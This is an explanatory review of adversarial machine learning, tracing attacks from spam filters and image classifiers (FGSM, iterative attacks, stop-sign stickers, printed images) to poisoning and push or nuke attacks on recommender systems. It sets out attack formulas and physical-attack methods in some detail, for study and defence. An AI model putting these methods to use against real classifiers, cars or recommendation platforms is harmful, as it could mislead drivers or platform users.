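# How adversarial examples spread from computer vision to recommender systems

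## How recommenders and image classifiers work, and where they can be attacked

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term in work on image classifiers. Changing pixel values by amounts too small to notice made networks mislabel pictures they had previously recognised correctly.

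Recommender systems, such as those that suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon, predict which items a user will like and show the highest-scoring ones as a ranked list. Researchers had known since the early 2000s that fake user accounts could distort these lists, but they began to apply findings from computer vision only around 2018. Image classifiers and recommenders compute quite different things, and these differences determined which attacks could be adapted from one field to the other.

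### Image classifiers

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to a label. Szegedy and colleagues write it as f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}, where m is the number of pixel values and k is the number of possible labels. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, m is 784, each value is a brightness between 0 and 1, and k is 10. The network computes a probability for every label, and the classifier returns the most probable one.

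Training uses a measure of how wrong the network is on a given picture, called the loss. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, which the training program uses to work out which way to move each parameter to make the loss smaller. The same calculus works for pixels, so an attacker can hold the parameters fixed, compute the slope of the loss for each pixel, and shift the pixels to make the loss larger. The added change is the perturbation, and its maximum allowed size is the budget, usually written as ε (epsilon).

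This works because of two properties of pictures. Pixel values are continuous, so a brightness of 0.50 can become 0.51. Small changes to those values also preserve the picture's meaning. A picture of a bus with slightly different pixels is still a picture of a bus, so if the label changes, the classifier has clearly made a mistake. The inputs to the most common kind of recommender have neither property.

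### Recommenders

A recommender is a function that takes a user and an item and returns a score. It scores every item the user has not yet chosen, ranks them and shows the top of the list. It learns the scores from a table with one row per user and one column per item. A cell may hold a rating, or just a mark that the user clicked on or bought the item. Nearly all cells are empty. In a dataset from Gowalla, a social network where people recorded the places they visited, 54,156 users and 52,400 places produced about 1.25 million visits, which leaves 99.96% of the table blank.

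*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes two basic ways to predict what a user will like. Content filtering uses descriptions of the items. At the internet radio service Pandora, for example, trained analysts scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. Collaborative filtering uses only the recorded behaviour of many users. If people who liked the same films as Joe also liked *Saving Private Ryan*, the system recommends it to him. This method works poorly for new items because there is no behaviour to learn from yet. Some systems therefore combine the two methods. A visually-aware recommender, for instance, adds features that an image network extracts from each product photo.

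Matrix factorisation is the collaborative method that matters most for the later cases. It gives each user u a short list of numbers, p_u, and each item i a list of the same length, q_i. These lists are embeddings. The score is their inner product:

ŷ_ui = p_u · q_i

To compute the dot product of two lists, we multiply the first number of one by the first number of the other, do the same for each remaining pair, and add up the results. Koren and colleagues illustrate the idea with films on a two-dimensional map. To show the arithmetic, we can use a smaller, invented example in which the first number stands for serious (positive) versus escapist (negative), and the second for the amount of action.

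| | Courtroom drama (1, 0) | War film (1, 1) | Car-chase comedy (−1, 1) | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 1) | 2 | 3 | −1 | war film, drama, comedy |
| Ben (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 | 3 | comedy, war film, drama |

Ana's score for the war film is 2×1 + 1×1 = 3. Ben dislikes serious films, so his score for the same film is −1×1 + 2×1 = 1.

In a real system, the training program adjusts all the embeddings until their products fit the recorded behaviour. Nobody chooses what the numbers stand for, and some of the dimensions have no meaning that a person could name. Koren and colleagues describe embeddings of 20 to 100 numbers. Because the program fits all the embeddings together, Ana's recommendations depend on what Ben and thousands of strangers did.

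### Ranking as a yes-or-no question

Fitting the products to known ratings works when users give ratings. Clicks and purchases are harder to use because they record only what people chose. A blank might mean that Ana dislikes the comedy or that she has never heard of it. The usual remedy was to write 0 in every blank and train the model to reproduce the table. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *BPR* that the blanks are the items the system will have to rank later, so a model flexible enough to fit the table perfectly would give them all a 0 and be unable to rank them.

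Their alternative, Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), trains on comparisons. If Ana watched the war film and did not watch the comedy, BPR assumes that she prefers the war film. Every such comparison is a triple (u, i, j): a user, an item the user chose and an item the user did not choose. Training minimises

L = Σ −ln σ(ŷ_ui − ŷ_uj) + λ‖Θ‖²

The sum runs over the triples. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Θ stands for all the model's parameters, which here are the embeddings. The last term penalises large parameter values so that the model does not merely memorise its data.

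In the example, Ana's scores for the war film and the comedy differ by 3 − (−1) = 4. Since σ(4) is about 0.98, this triple adds only about 0.02 to the loss. Now suppose Ben had watched the courtroom drama and skipped the comedy. His scores for the two differ by −1 − 3 = −4, σ(−4) is about 0.02, and the triple adds about 4.02. The training program would then pull Ben's embedding towards the drama's and push it away from the comedy's.

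The same formula describes a classifier that takes the triple as input and predicts whether u prefers i to j. The model's probability for "yes" is σ(ŷ_ui − ŷ_uj), and the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer is the ordinary loss for training yes-or-no classifiers. The training triples all have the answer "yes", but swapping i and j turns any of them into a "no". Rendle and colleagues described their criterion this way when they introduced it, writing that it tries to "classify the difference of two predictions".

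Nine years after BPR was published, He, He and colleagues (2018) used it to bring adversarial examples from vision to recommenders for the first time, in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*. They reasoned that if small calculated changes can fool image classifiers, and BPR trains what amounts to a classifier, then recommenders trained with BPR are probably fragile too. This argument from analogy needed to be tested by experiment. The mathematics carries over because BPR has a loss with a gradient, but each input is a triple of identification numbers, which can't be changed slightly the way pixel values can.

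Getting comparisons right is also different from producing a good list, and researchers grade the list. They typically withhold one item that each user chose, train the model on everything else, and check whether it recommends the withheld item. Hit ratio at K is the share of users whose top K recommendations include that item. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) also accounts for the item's position. With one withheld item per user, the score is 1 if the item ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks third, about 0.15 if it ranks hundredth, and 0 if it is missing from the list.

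Suppose a shop has 10,000 items and the withheld one drops from first place to 101st. Only 100 of its 9,999 comparisons with other items have flipped, so the yes-or-no classifier is still right 99% of the time. But the item is no longer in the top 100, so that user's top-100 hit ratio and nDCG both fall from 1 to 0. A ranking can therefore fail badly while the classifier remains accurate, which has no close parallel in labelling a single picture.

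### When and where an attacker can intervene

Attacks on machine learning fall into two groups by timing. Test-time attacks, or evasion, alter the input to a trained model, while training-time attacks, or poisoning, alter the data the model learns from. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra, 2020) applies this division to both computer vision and recommender systems. The US standards agency's current taxonomy of attacks also separates evasion from poisoning (NIST, 2025).

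Altering a picture before a classifier sees it is a test-time attack. Against pure collaborative filtering the same move makes no sense. The input is a user number and an item number, and the model uses them only to look up two rows of embeddings. Item 4,711 plus 0.01 is not an item, and item 4,712 may be a toaster. Merra (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis on the subject, concludes that nobody can mount a test-time attack on such a model without touching its parameters. He lists three places where an attacker can add a perturbation:

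- **The recorded behaviour.** Anyone who can open accounts can add clicks and ratings, and the model will learn from them.
- **The content.** Where a recommender uses photos or other descriptions of items, a seller who uploads them can alter them. Here the attacker gets back continuous pixels and can work before or after training.
- **The parameters.** Embeddings are continuous, so the arithmetic from vision applies to them directly.

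In the example, the last of these could mean adding 0.4 to both numbers of the courtroom drama's embedding, which changes it from (1, 0) to (1.4, 0.4). Ana's score for the drama then rises from 2 to 3.2, putting it above the war film. Ben's score for it also rises, from −1 to −0.6, but the drama stays at the bottom of his list.

An outsider has no obvious way to change a recommender's parameters directly, however. Someone who could rewrite a company's embeddings could presumably rewrite its recommendations as well. Merra therefore describes attacks on parameters as ideal attacks, which researchers use to test how stable a model is in the worst case. These attacks are also hard to classify by timing. Merra counts them as test-time attacks in one passage of his thesis but labels them "poisoning" in a table. Their results are much stronger evidence about a model's stability than about what a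 dishonest seller could achieve.

The recorded behaviour is far easier for an attacker to reach, but the effects of tampering with it are harder to predict. Deldjoo and colleagues note that because a recommendation draws on many people's records, one false record may have little effect among the honest ones, or its influence may spread through similar users to people the attacker never dealt with.

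### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the system's outputs and perhaps some public data. Intermediate cases are called grey-box. White-box attacks are easier to calculate because the gradient is available. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) gave their attacker full knowledge of the recommender. They conceded that this seems extreme, but argued that it allows a sound test of how vulnerable these systems are to a highly motivated attacker.

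Recent work tends to assume that the attacker knows less. In *IndirectAD* (2025), an attack for promoting items, the attacker does not know the model and has only part of its training data. With that part, the attacker can train a substitute model and plan the attack on it before creating accounts on the real platform. The substitute helps only if an attack planned on one model also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed this tendency, called transferability, between image networks. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) justifies the assumption of partial data by noting that many people buy from Amazon without leaving a review, so outsiders see only a fraction of the purchases.

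Attackers on recommenders have two main aims. One is to move a particular item up the lists ("push") or down them ("nuke"). A seller might want to push its own new product or nuke a competitor's. The other aim is to ruin the recommendations as a whole, so that users stop trusting the platform. Security researchers call the first an attack on integrity and the second an attack on availability. Li and colleagues computed both kinds of attack. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) explains that their availability attack changes the predictions for the blank cells as much as possible, their integrity attack changes the popularity of chosen items, and a hybrid puts a weight on each aim.

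In computer vision, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. Recommender researchers use the same two terms, but their target is an item, and a targeted attack succeeds by moving that item in many users' lists at once. The two kinds of attack also need different measurements. A fall in nDCG shows that the lists have got worse overall, but nDCG may barely change under a push attack, because one extra item in tenth place has little effect on the average. For push attacks, researchers therefore count how many lists the pushed item has entered.

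A 2018 paper by He and colleagues opened with the best-known picture from the vision literature, a panda that a classifier mistook for a gibbon. It stated that no one had studied such adversarial phenomena in information retrieval, the field that covers search and recommendation. Deldjoo and colleagues also consider that paper the first such study, while Merra dates recommender researchers' interest from 2017. Either date is about four or five years after the work of Szegedy and colleagues, although recommender researchers had been studying dishonest users for well over a decade and already trained their models with gradients. What did they take from vision, when, and why not sooner?

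## The panda classified as a gibbon

In 2014, three Google researchers slightly changed the pixels of a panda photograph, and a classifier mistook the panda for a gibbon. The idea of altering an input to fool a trained classifier was already ten years old and had started with spam.

### Spam filters and malware detectors

Naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of 2004, learns how much more often each word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. It turns these ratios into logarithms, adds up the logarithms for the words in a new email, and marks the email as spam if the total passes a threshold. A spammer can therefore keep the sales pitch unchanged and add words typical of legitimate mail until the total drops below the threshold.

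In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tested a spam filter on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. The filter missed 94 of the spam emails in their original form, and all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that checks whether an email could be a disguised version of more obvious spam, and it missed only 93. But they assumed that the spammer and the filter's designer know each other's costs and aims, which they admitted is unlikely in practice.

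In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) count such spam emails among the first adversarial examples and object to papers that date the subject from 2014. They write that until 2013 researchers still hoped only linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs, were this easy to evade. Two other researchers had attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and got only 0.025% of their samples past it. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this detector.

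In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used the gradient instead. A nonlinear classifier's gradient changes from input to input, so their program takes a small step that lowers the "malicious" score, recomputes the gradient and steps again. If the sample moves too far from the original, the program pulls it back to the permitted distance.

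The first experiment turned a handwritten 3 into an image that a classifier labelled 7, although it only weakly resembled a 7. A more realistic experiment tried to get malicious PDFs past a detector. Removing objects can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker without the detector's parameters or training data did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files that the real detector had labelled. Neural networks were harder to evade at first because, for many malicious files, small changes barely affected the score, so the attacker couldn't tell which keywords to add. Adding a term to the attack's objective that pulled files towards typical legitimate ones largely solved that problem.

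### The discovery in image networks

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what image networks had learned, not to evade them, so they searched for the smallest change that would alter a picture's label. They expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

For a picture x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that satisfies two conditions:

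minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The first condition requires the classifier to return the wrong label, and the second keeps every pixel within the legal range of brightness. No formula gives the answer for a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, by minimising c|r| + loss(x + r, l). The number c sets how much weight the size of the change has relative to reaching the wrong label, and they had to search for a suitable c for every picture. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) describes the method as needing too much computation to be practical.

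The attack worked every time on every network tested. It made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a series of randomly chosen pictures as ostriches. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still labeled correctly. Calculated changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

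The more surprising result was transferability. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. They then altered test digits to fool the first network and gave them to the second:

| Change to the test digits | Standard deviation | Error of the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated for the first network | 0.06 | 5.9% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.4% |
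| Calculated for the first network, then enlarged | 0.1 | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.7% |

Among small networks trained to read digits, the smallest change that fools one network often fails on another, probably because it only just crosses the first network's boundary between two labels. Enlarging the change makes it much more likely to fool the second network. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* later found that minimal changes transferred less well between deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

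Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, so rare that an ordinary test never includes one, yet present very close to every picture. They said they had no deep understanding of why this might be. The suggestion fits poorly with transferability, since there is no obvious reason why two separately trained networks should misclassify the same rare inputs.

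### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. Consider one linear unit, which computes the inner product of its weights and its inputs, w · x. With a perturbation η, the result is w · x + w · η. Suppose no input may change by more than ε. The attacker then gets the largest increase by raising every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every input that has a negative weight by ε:

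η = ε sign(w)

If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the unit's activation grows by ε × m × n. Because the budget ε does not depend on n, the effect grows with the number of inputs.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With ε = 0.007 and an assumed average weight of 0.1, the calculated change shifts the activation by 0.007 × 0.1 × 150,528, or about 105. If each value instead went up or down by 0.007 at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.27. On a 784-pixel digit, the calculated change would shift the activation by only 0.55.

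Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Designers choose components that behave in nearly linear ways because these are easier to train. If that is right, an attacker can treat the network's loss J as a straight slope around the picture:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

Here θ stands for the parameters, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient, with one slope per pixel value. The attacker wants to make the last term as large as possible without changing any value by more than ε. This is the same problem as before with slopes in place of weights, so it has the same solution:

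η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Suppose three pixel values have slopes of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.01. With ε = 0.007, FGSM changes them by +0.007, −0.007 and +0.007, and the loss rises by about 0.007 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.01) = 0.005. The third value changes as much as the first, although it affects the loss much less, because ε limits each value separately and leaving one unchanged wouldn't allow a larger change to another. FGSM needs one backward pass through the network, while L-BFGS needs a long search.

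Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After they added 0.007 times the sign of the gradient, the network classified the result as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the two images look the same to a person. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the figure with these numbers.

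The attack was also very artificial. The change was about the size of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit picture. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* explains that the researchers applied it to the more precise 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and that it was too small to alter the 8-bit version. If so, saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would have erased the change.

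The broader evidence came from tests on smaller images, with larger changes to the pixels. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, FGSM made a simple linear classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A maxout network, a type of neural network built from nearly linear pieces, was wrong on 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended it on the grounds that each pixel basically records ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits easily.

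### Adversarial training as a defence and a regulariser

Because FGSM is so cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could run it at every step of training. Their adversarial training minimises a mixture of two losses:

α J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

The first term is the loss on the original picture. The second is the loss on the picture after an FGSM attack on the current network, with the correct label kept. They set α to 0.5, giving the two equal weight. The attack changes as the parameters change, so the network can't just memorise a fixed set of altered pictures.

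Adversarial training cut the error on adversarial MNIST examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network remained overconfident in its wrong answers, with an average confidence of 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size made little difference. The error on adversarial examples was then 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Random changes mostly cancel out, as in the linear unit example, so the network rarely trains on a difficult case.

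The error on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, or about ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test digits. A larger network improved from 1.14% to an average of 0.782% over five runs, roughly level with the best earlier result of 0.79%. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore offered adversarial training as a regulariser as well as a defence. A regulariser discourages a model from memorising its training data, as the penalty on large parameters does in BPR. Their abstract reports the lower error on ordinary digits but not the drop from 89.4% to 17.9% on adversarial examples. Recommender researchers also first adopted adversarial training to improve results on ordinary data.

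It was less clear which numbers to perturb. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on adversarial examples, but their results improved only when they perturbed the outputs of layers inside the network. Goodfellow and colleagues usually did better by perturbing the picture itself. When they perturbed internal layers whose values had no upper limit, training made those values very large, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect. The same problem is a concern for recommenders, whose embeddings are also internal values with no upper limit.

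### Repeated steps and the dispute over linearity

FGSM measures the slope once, at the original picture, but the slope may be different by the end of the step. The iterative form takes several smaller steps and measures again before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + a sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

The attack starts from the original picture and takes steps of size *a*. After each step, "clip" moves any pixel value more than ε from its original back to that limit, and keeps it within the legal range of brightness. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker steps so as to reduce the loss for that label instead. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the iterative and targeted versions to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Biggio and colleagues had already used the general procedure of repeating small steps and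 pulling the sample back within a limit. Biggio and Roli complain that deep-learning researchers rediscovered it independently.

If a network's loss were linear within the perturbation budget, repeating the FGSM step would gain nothing over the first step. Repeating it does help, which is a reason to doubt the strict form of the linear explanation.

Goodfellow and colleagues had evidence beyond the success of FGSM. Moving further in the gradient's direction kept producing wrong labels over a wide range, which suggests that adversarial examples don't lie in tiny isolated pockets. Their account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights and so make errors when inputs are shifted in the same direction. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial example, they chose the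 same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a strongly nonlinear type of network, the figure was 54.3%.

Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and the paper counted how many pieces the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version crossed. The line crossed many, whereas it would have stayed within one if the network were linear around the picture. FGSM directions also tended to cross more pieces than random directions did. The paper concludes that this "falsifies" the explanation's basic assumption.

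It does rule out a single straight slope. A looser version of the theory could still hold, because many pieces that slope roughly the same way can add up to a large change. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described the network's outputs as piecewise linear. FGSM needs only a useful direction, so it can work even if the theory behind it is partly wrong.

### Where image classifiers stand now

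The defence that lasted in vision was adversarial training with the iterative attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with its standard formulation:

min over θ of the average of [max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + η, y)]

The inner part searches for the worst perturbation within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the network to do as well as possible against it. Their usual test was CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255, or eight brightness steps on a scale of 255.

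Many other defences looked strong only because researchers had tested them with weak attacks. AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, gave researchers a standard test. According to *Auto-ART*, when AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models, the reported accuracy under attack proved more than ten percentage points too high for most of them. The public leaderboard RobustBench now collects the results. *VanillaBench* (2026), which examines how much ordinary accuracy robust classifiers lose, counts 98 models on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 list and 30 on its ImageNet list. Researchers can also download the defended models, and *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) used 92 of them to study transferable attacks.

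Robustness has improved a lot but is far from solved. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested 17 published robust classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with changes limited to four brightness steps out of 255. The 11 that did worst against a 100-step iterative attack correctly labelled between 69.6% and 79.1% of the unaltered pictures, but only between 38.8% and 53.6% under AutoAttack. Even the model that scored 53.6% lost more than 21 percentage points.

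These figures also apply only to perturbations that can change every pixel a little. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging option, the models did worse than random guessing.

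## The stop-sign stickers and the adversarial patch

The panda attack required the attacker to feed a digital image directly to the classifier. A car or a phone takes its own pictures, so an attacker outside the laboratory has to change the object itself, and the change must still work when a camera photographs it.

Three 2017 papers that used stickers to fool neural networks are easy to confuse. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers, calculated to fool a classifier, on a stop sign. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues printed a sticker that makes classifiers report a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg stuck an ordinary Post-it note on a stop sign, which worked only because they had tampered with the network's training. All three came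 after a simpler experiment with an office printer.

### Printed photographs

Kurakin and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures, printed them, photographed the sheets with a phone and ran the photos through Inception v3, the network they had used to calculate the changes. They did not design the changes to survive printing. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let a program straighten the photo and cut out the pictures.

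The experiment compared FGSM, its iterative form and a targeted iterative attack that aims for the label the network rates least likely, so a picture of a dog might be labelled an aeroplane. The table shows how often the network's top prediction was correct. Each row uses a different random set of 102 pictures, and the budgets are in brightness steps out of 255.

| Attack | Altered file | Photo of altered print | Photo of unaltered print |
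|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Iterative, budget 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Least likely label, budget 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Least likely label, budget 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

The iterative attack that fooled the network most often with image files did so least often with photos of printed images. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks rely on finer patterns, which printing and photographing easily destroy, while FGSM makes a cruder change. They concluded that an attacker using FGSM with a budget of 16 could expect the network to mislabel about two thirds of the photos. But the network also mislabelled a fifth of the unaltered prints, so the attack accounts for about 43 percentage points of that error rate.

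In computer tests of individual distortions, changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the successful FGSM and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80% or 90% of the iterative attacks. In a separate demonstration, a printed picture of a washing machine fooled a phone app that ran a different network.

In their main experiment, Kurakin and colleagues took every photo in normal indoor light with the camera pointing roughly straight at the page. They didn't control the angle and lighting carefully, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, overstates the variation when it describes both as unconstrained. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), another review, says that the prints seem to work only in such limited settings.

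*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a later repetition in which the unmodified attacks did worse. Printing destroyed ordinary FGSM and iterative perturbations with budgets of 2 to 16, and the network labelled the photographed pictures correctly. When the attack calculated its loss from the network's predictions on the photographed versions, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. So a nearly invisible change can survive being printed on a flat sheet of paper, but the attacker may have to account for the effects of the printer and the camera.

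### The objection from moving cameras

A car's camera captures a road sign many times as the car approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that this protects the car from altered signs. If such a sign fools the car only from a narrow range of distances, the car will still read it correctly in most video frames and will usually do the right thing.

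Lu and colleagues tested this with YOLO, an object detector, which finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels the boxes. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-size sign from a few metres away. They allowed large changes to the images, up to 51 brightness steps for FGSM.

At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered with the iterative attack. At 1.5 metres it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. This is weak evidence for safety because at that distance YOLO also missed nearly three quarters of the unaltered signs.

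Contrary to the simple version of the argument, they also found that FGSM changes calculated for a traffic-sign classifier worked better from further away. The changes cut the recognition rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues explained that these patterns were coarser and so easier to see at a distance. Each pattern worked best at a particular distance, which left open whether someone could calculate one that works at many distances.

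OpenAI soon produced a picture of a cat that a classifier got wrong at several scales, though the fur was only slightly blurred. A second cat picture also fooled the classifier when rotated, but the tampering was obvious.

### Stickers that work from many viewpoints

Eykholt and colleagues wanted a pattern for a real stop sign that would make a classifier read it as a speed limit. They started with photos of stop signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then added artificial variation by cropping the photos, changing their brightness and distorting them. Their program looked for one perturbation δ that works on all of them:

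minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(δ) + average over photos xᵢ of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

The last term measures how well the stickers fool the classifier f across the photos. J is the loss for the label the attacker wants, y*, and it is low when f is close to giving that label. Tᵢ moves the stickers with the sign, so if the sign is at an angle in photo i, the stickers are too. Averaging the loss over the photos favours patterns that work fairly well in all of them. Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.1 at 5 feet and 5 at 40 feet, while another has a loss of 1 at both. Their averages are 2.55 and 1, so this term favours the second.

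M is a mask that is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, because an attacker can't change the background behind a sign. To choose where the stickers go, Eykholt and colleagues first let the program alter the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrates the change in a few spots. They then put sticker shapes on those spots and ran the program again. The first term of the formula keeps the change small, and λ sets the weight of that term. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

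The researchers attacked two classifiers whose parameters they fully knew. LISA-CNN distinguishes the 17 most common signs in a US dataset and was 91% accurate on ordinary test pictures. GTSRB-CNN was trained on a German dataset in which the researchers had replaced the German stop signs with American ones, and it was 95.7% accurate. They tried to make LISA-CNN classify a stop sign as a speed limit of 45, and GTSRB-CNN classify it as a speed limit of 80.

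In the laboratory, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. For the road test, they fixed a phone to a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign and drove straight towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. They ran the classifier on every tenth frame. The percentages show how often the classifier gave the target label.

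| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a subtly altered sign covering the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers that look like the graffiti "LOVE" and "HATE" | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | no test |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The 80% in the last row means 12 successes from 15 viewpoints, and some of those were narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with the black and white stickers a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and 31% of being a stop sign. The method also worked on household objects. A single sticker made Inception v3 call a microwave a phone in nine of ten photos.

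These stickers are plainly visible. Eykholt and colleagues pointed out that a physical change can't be too faint for a camera to register. They therefore designed the stickers to resemble graffiti, which drivers see often and ignore.

### From cropped pictures to commercial cars

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the stickers fooled classifiers at high rates in "practical driveby settings". But Eykholt and colleagues cropped every picture by hand before classifying it, so the classifiers never had to find the sign.

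In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that the stickers did not fool standard object detectors. They ran two such detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's own photos and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as the real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping closely to a sign and resizing the result removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which the stickers were supposed to withstand. A real detector draws its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern would also have to work when off-centre. They added that an attack on a road-sign classifier is no threat by itself, because no application needs to classify close-cropped pictures of signs.

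Cropping mattered, but it doesn't explain everything. When Eykholt and colleagues repeated the test with looser, partly random crops, the stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, and still produced some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. The detector test was also limited because its stickers had been made for two small classifiers, so their failure on YOLO may show only that they transferred badly. The test couldn't show that YOLO would resist stickers made for it, and Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune.

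Two months later, three of the four critics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) that they had made physical objects that deceived Faster R-CNN and YOLO, although the objects needed large perturbations. Eykholt and colleagues also reported that an improved version of their method worked against YOLO. These results showed that such objects could exist, but it was still unclear how well they would work against the systems in cars on sale.

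*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial traffic-sign recognition system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a car's sign reader in real driving conditions, even though the attackers had no access to the reader's model.

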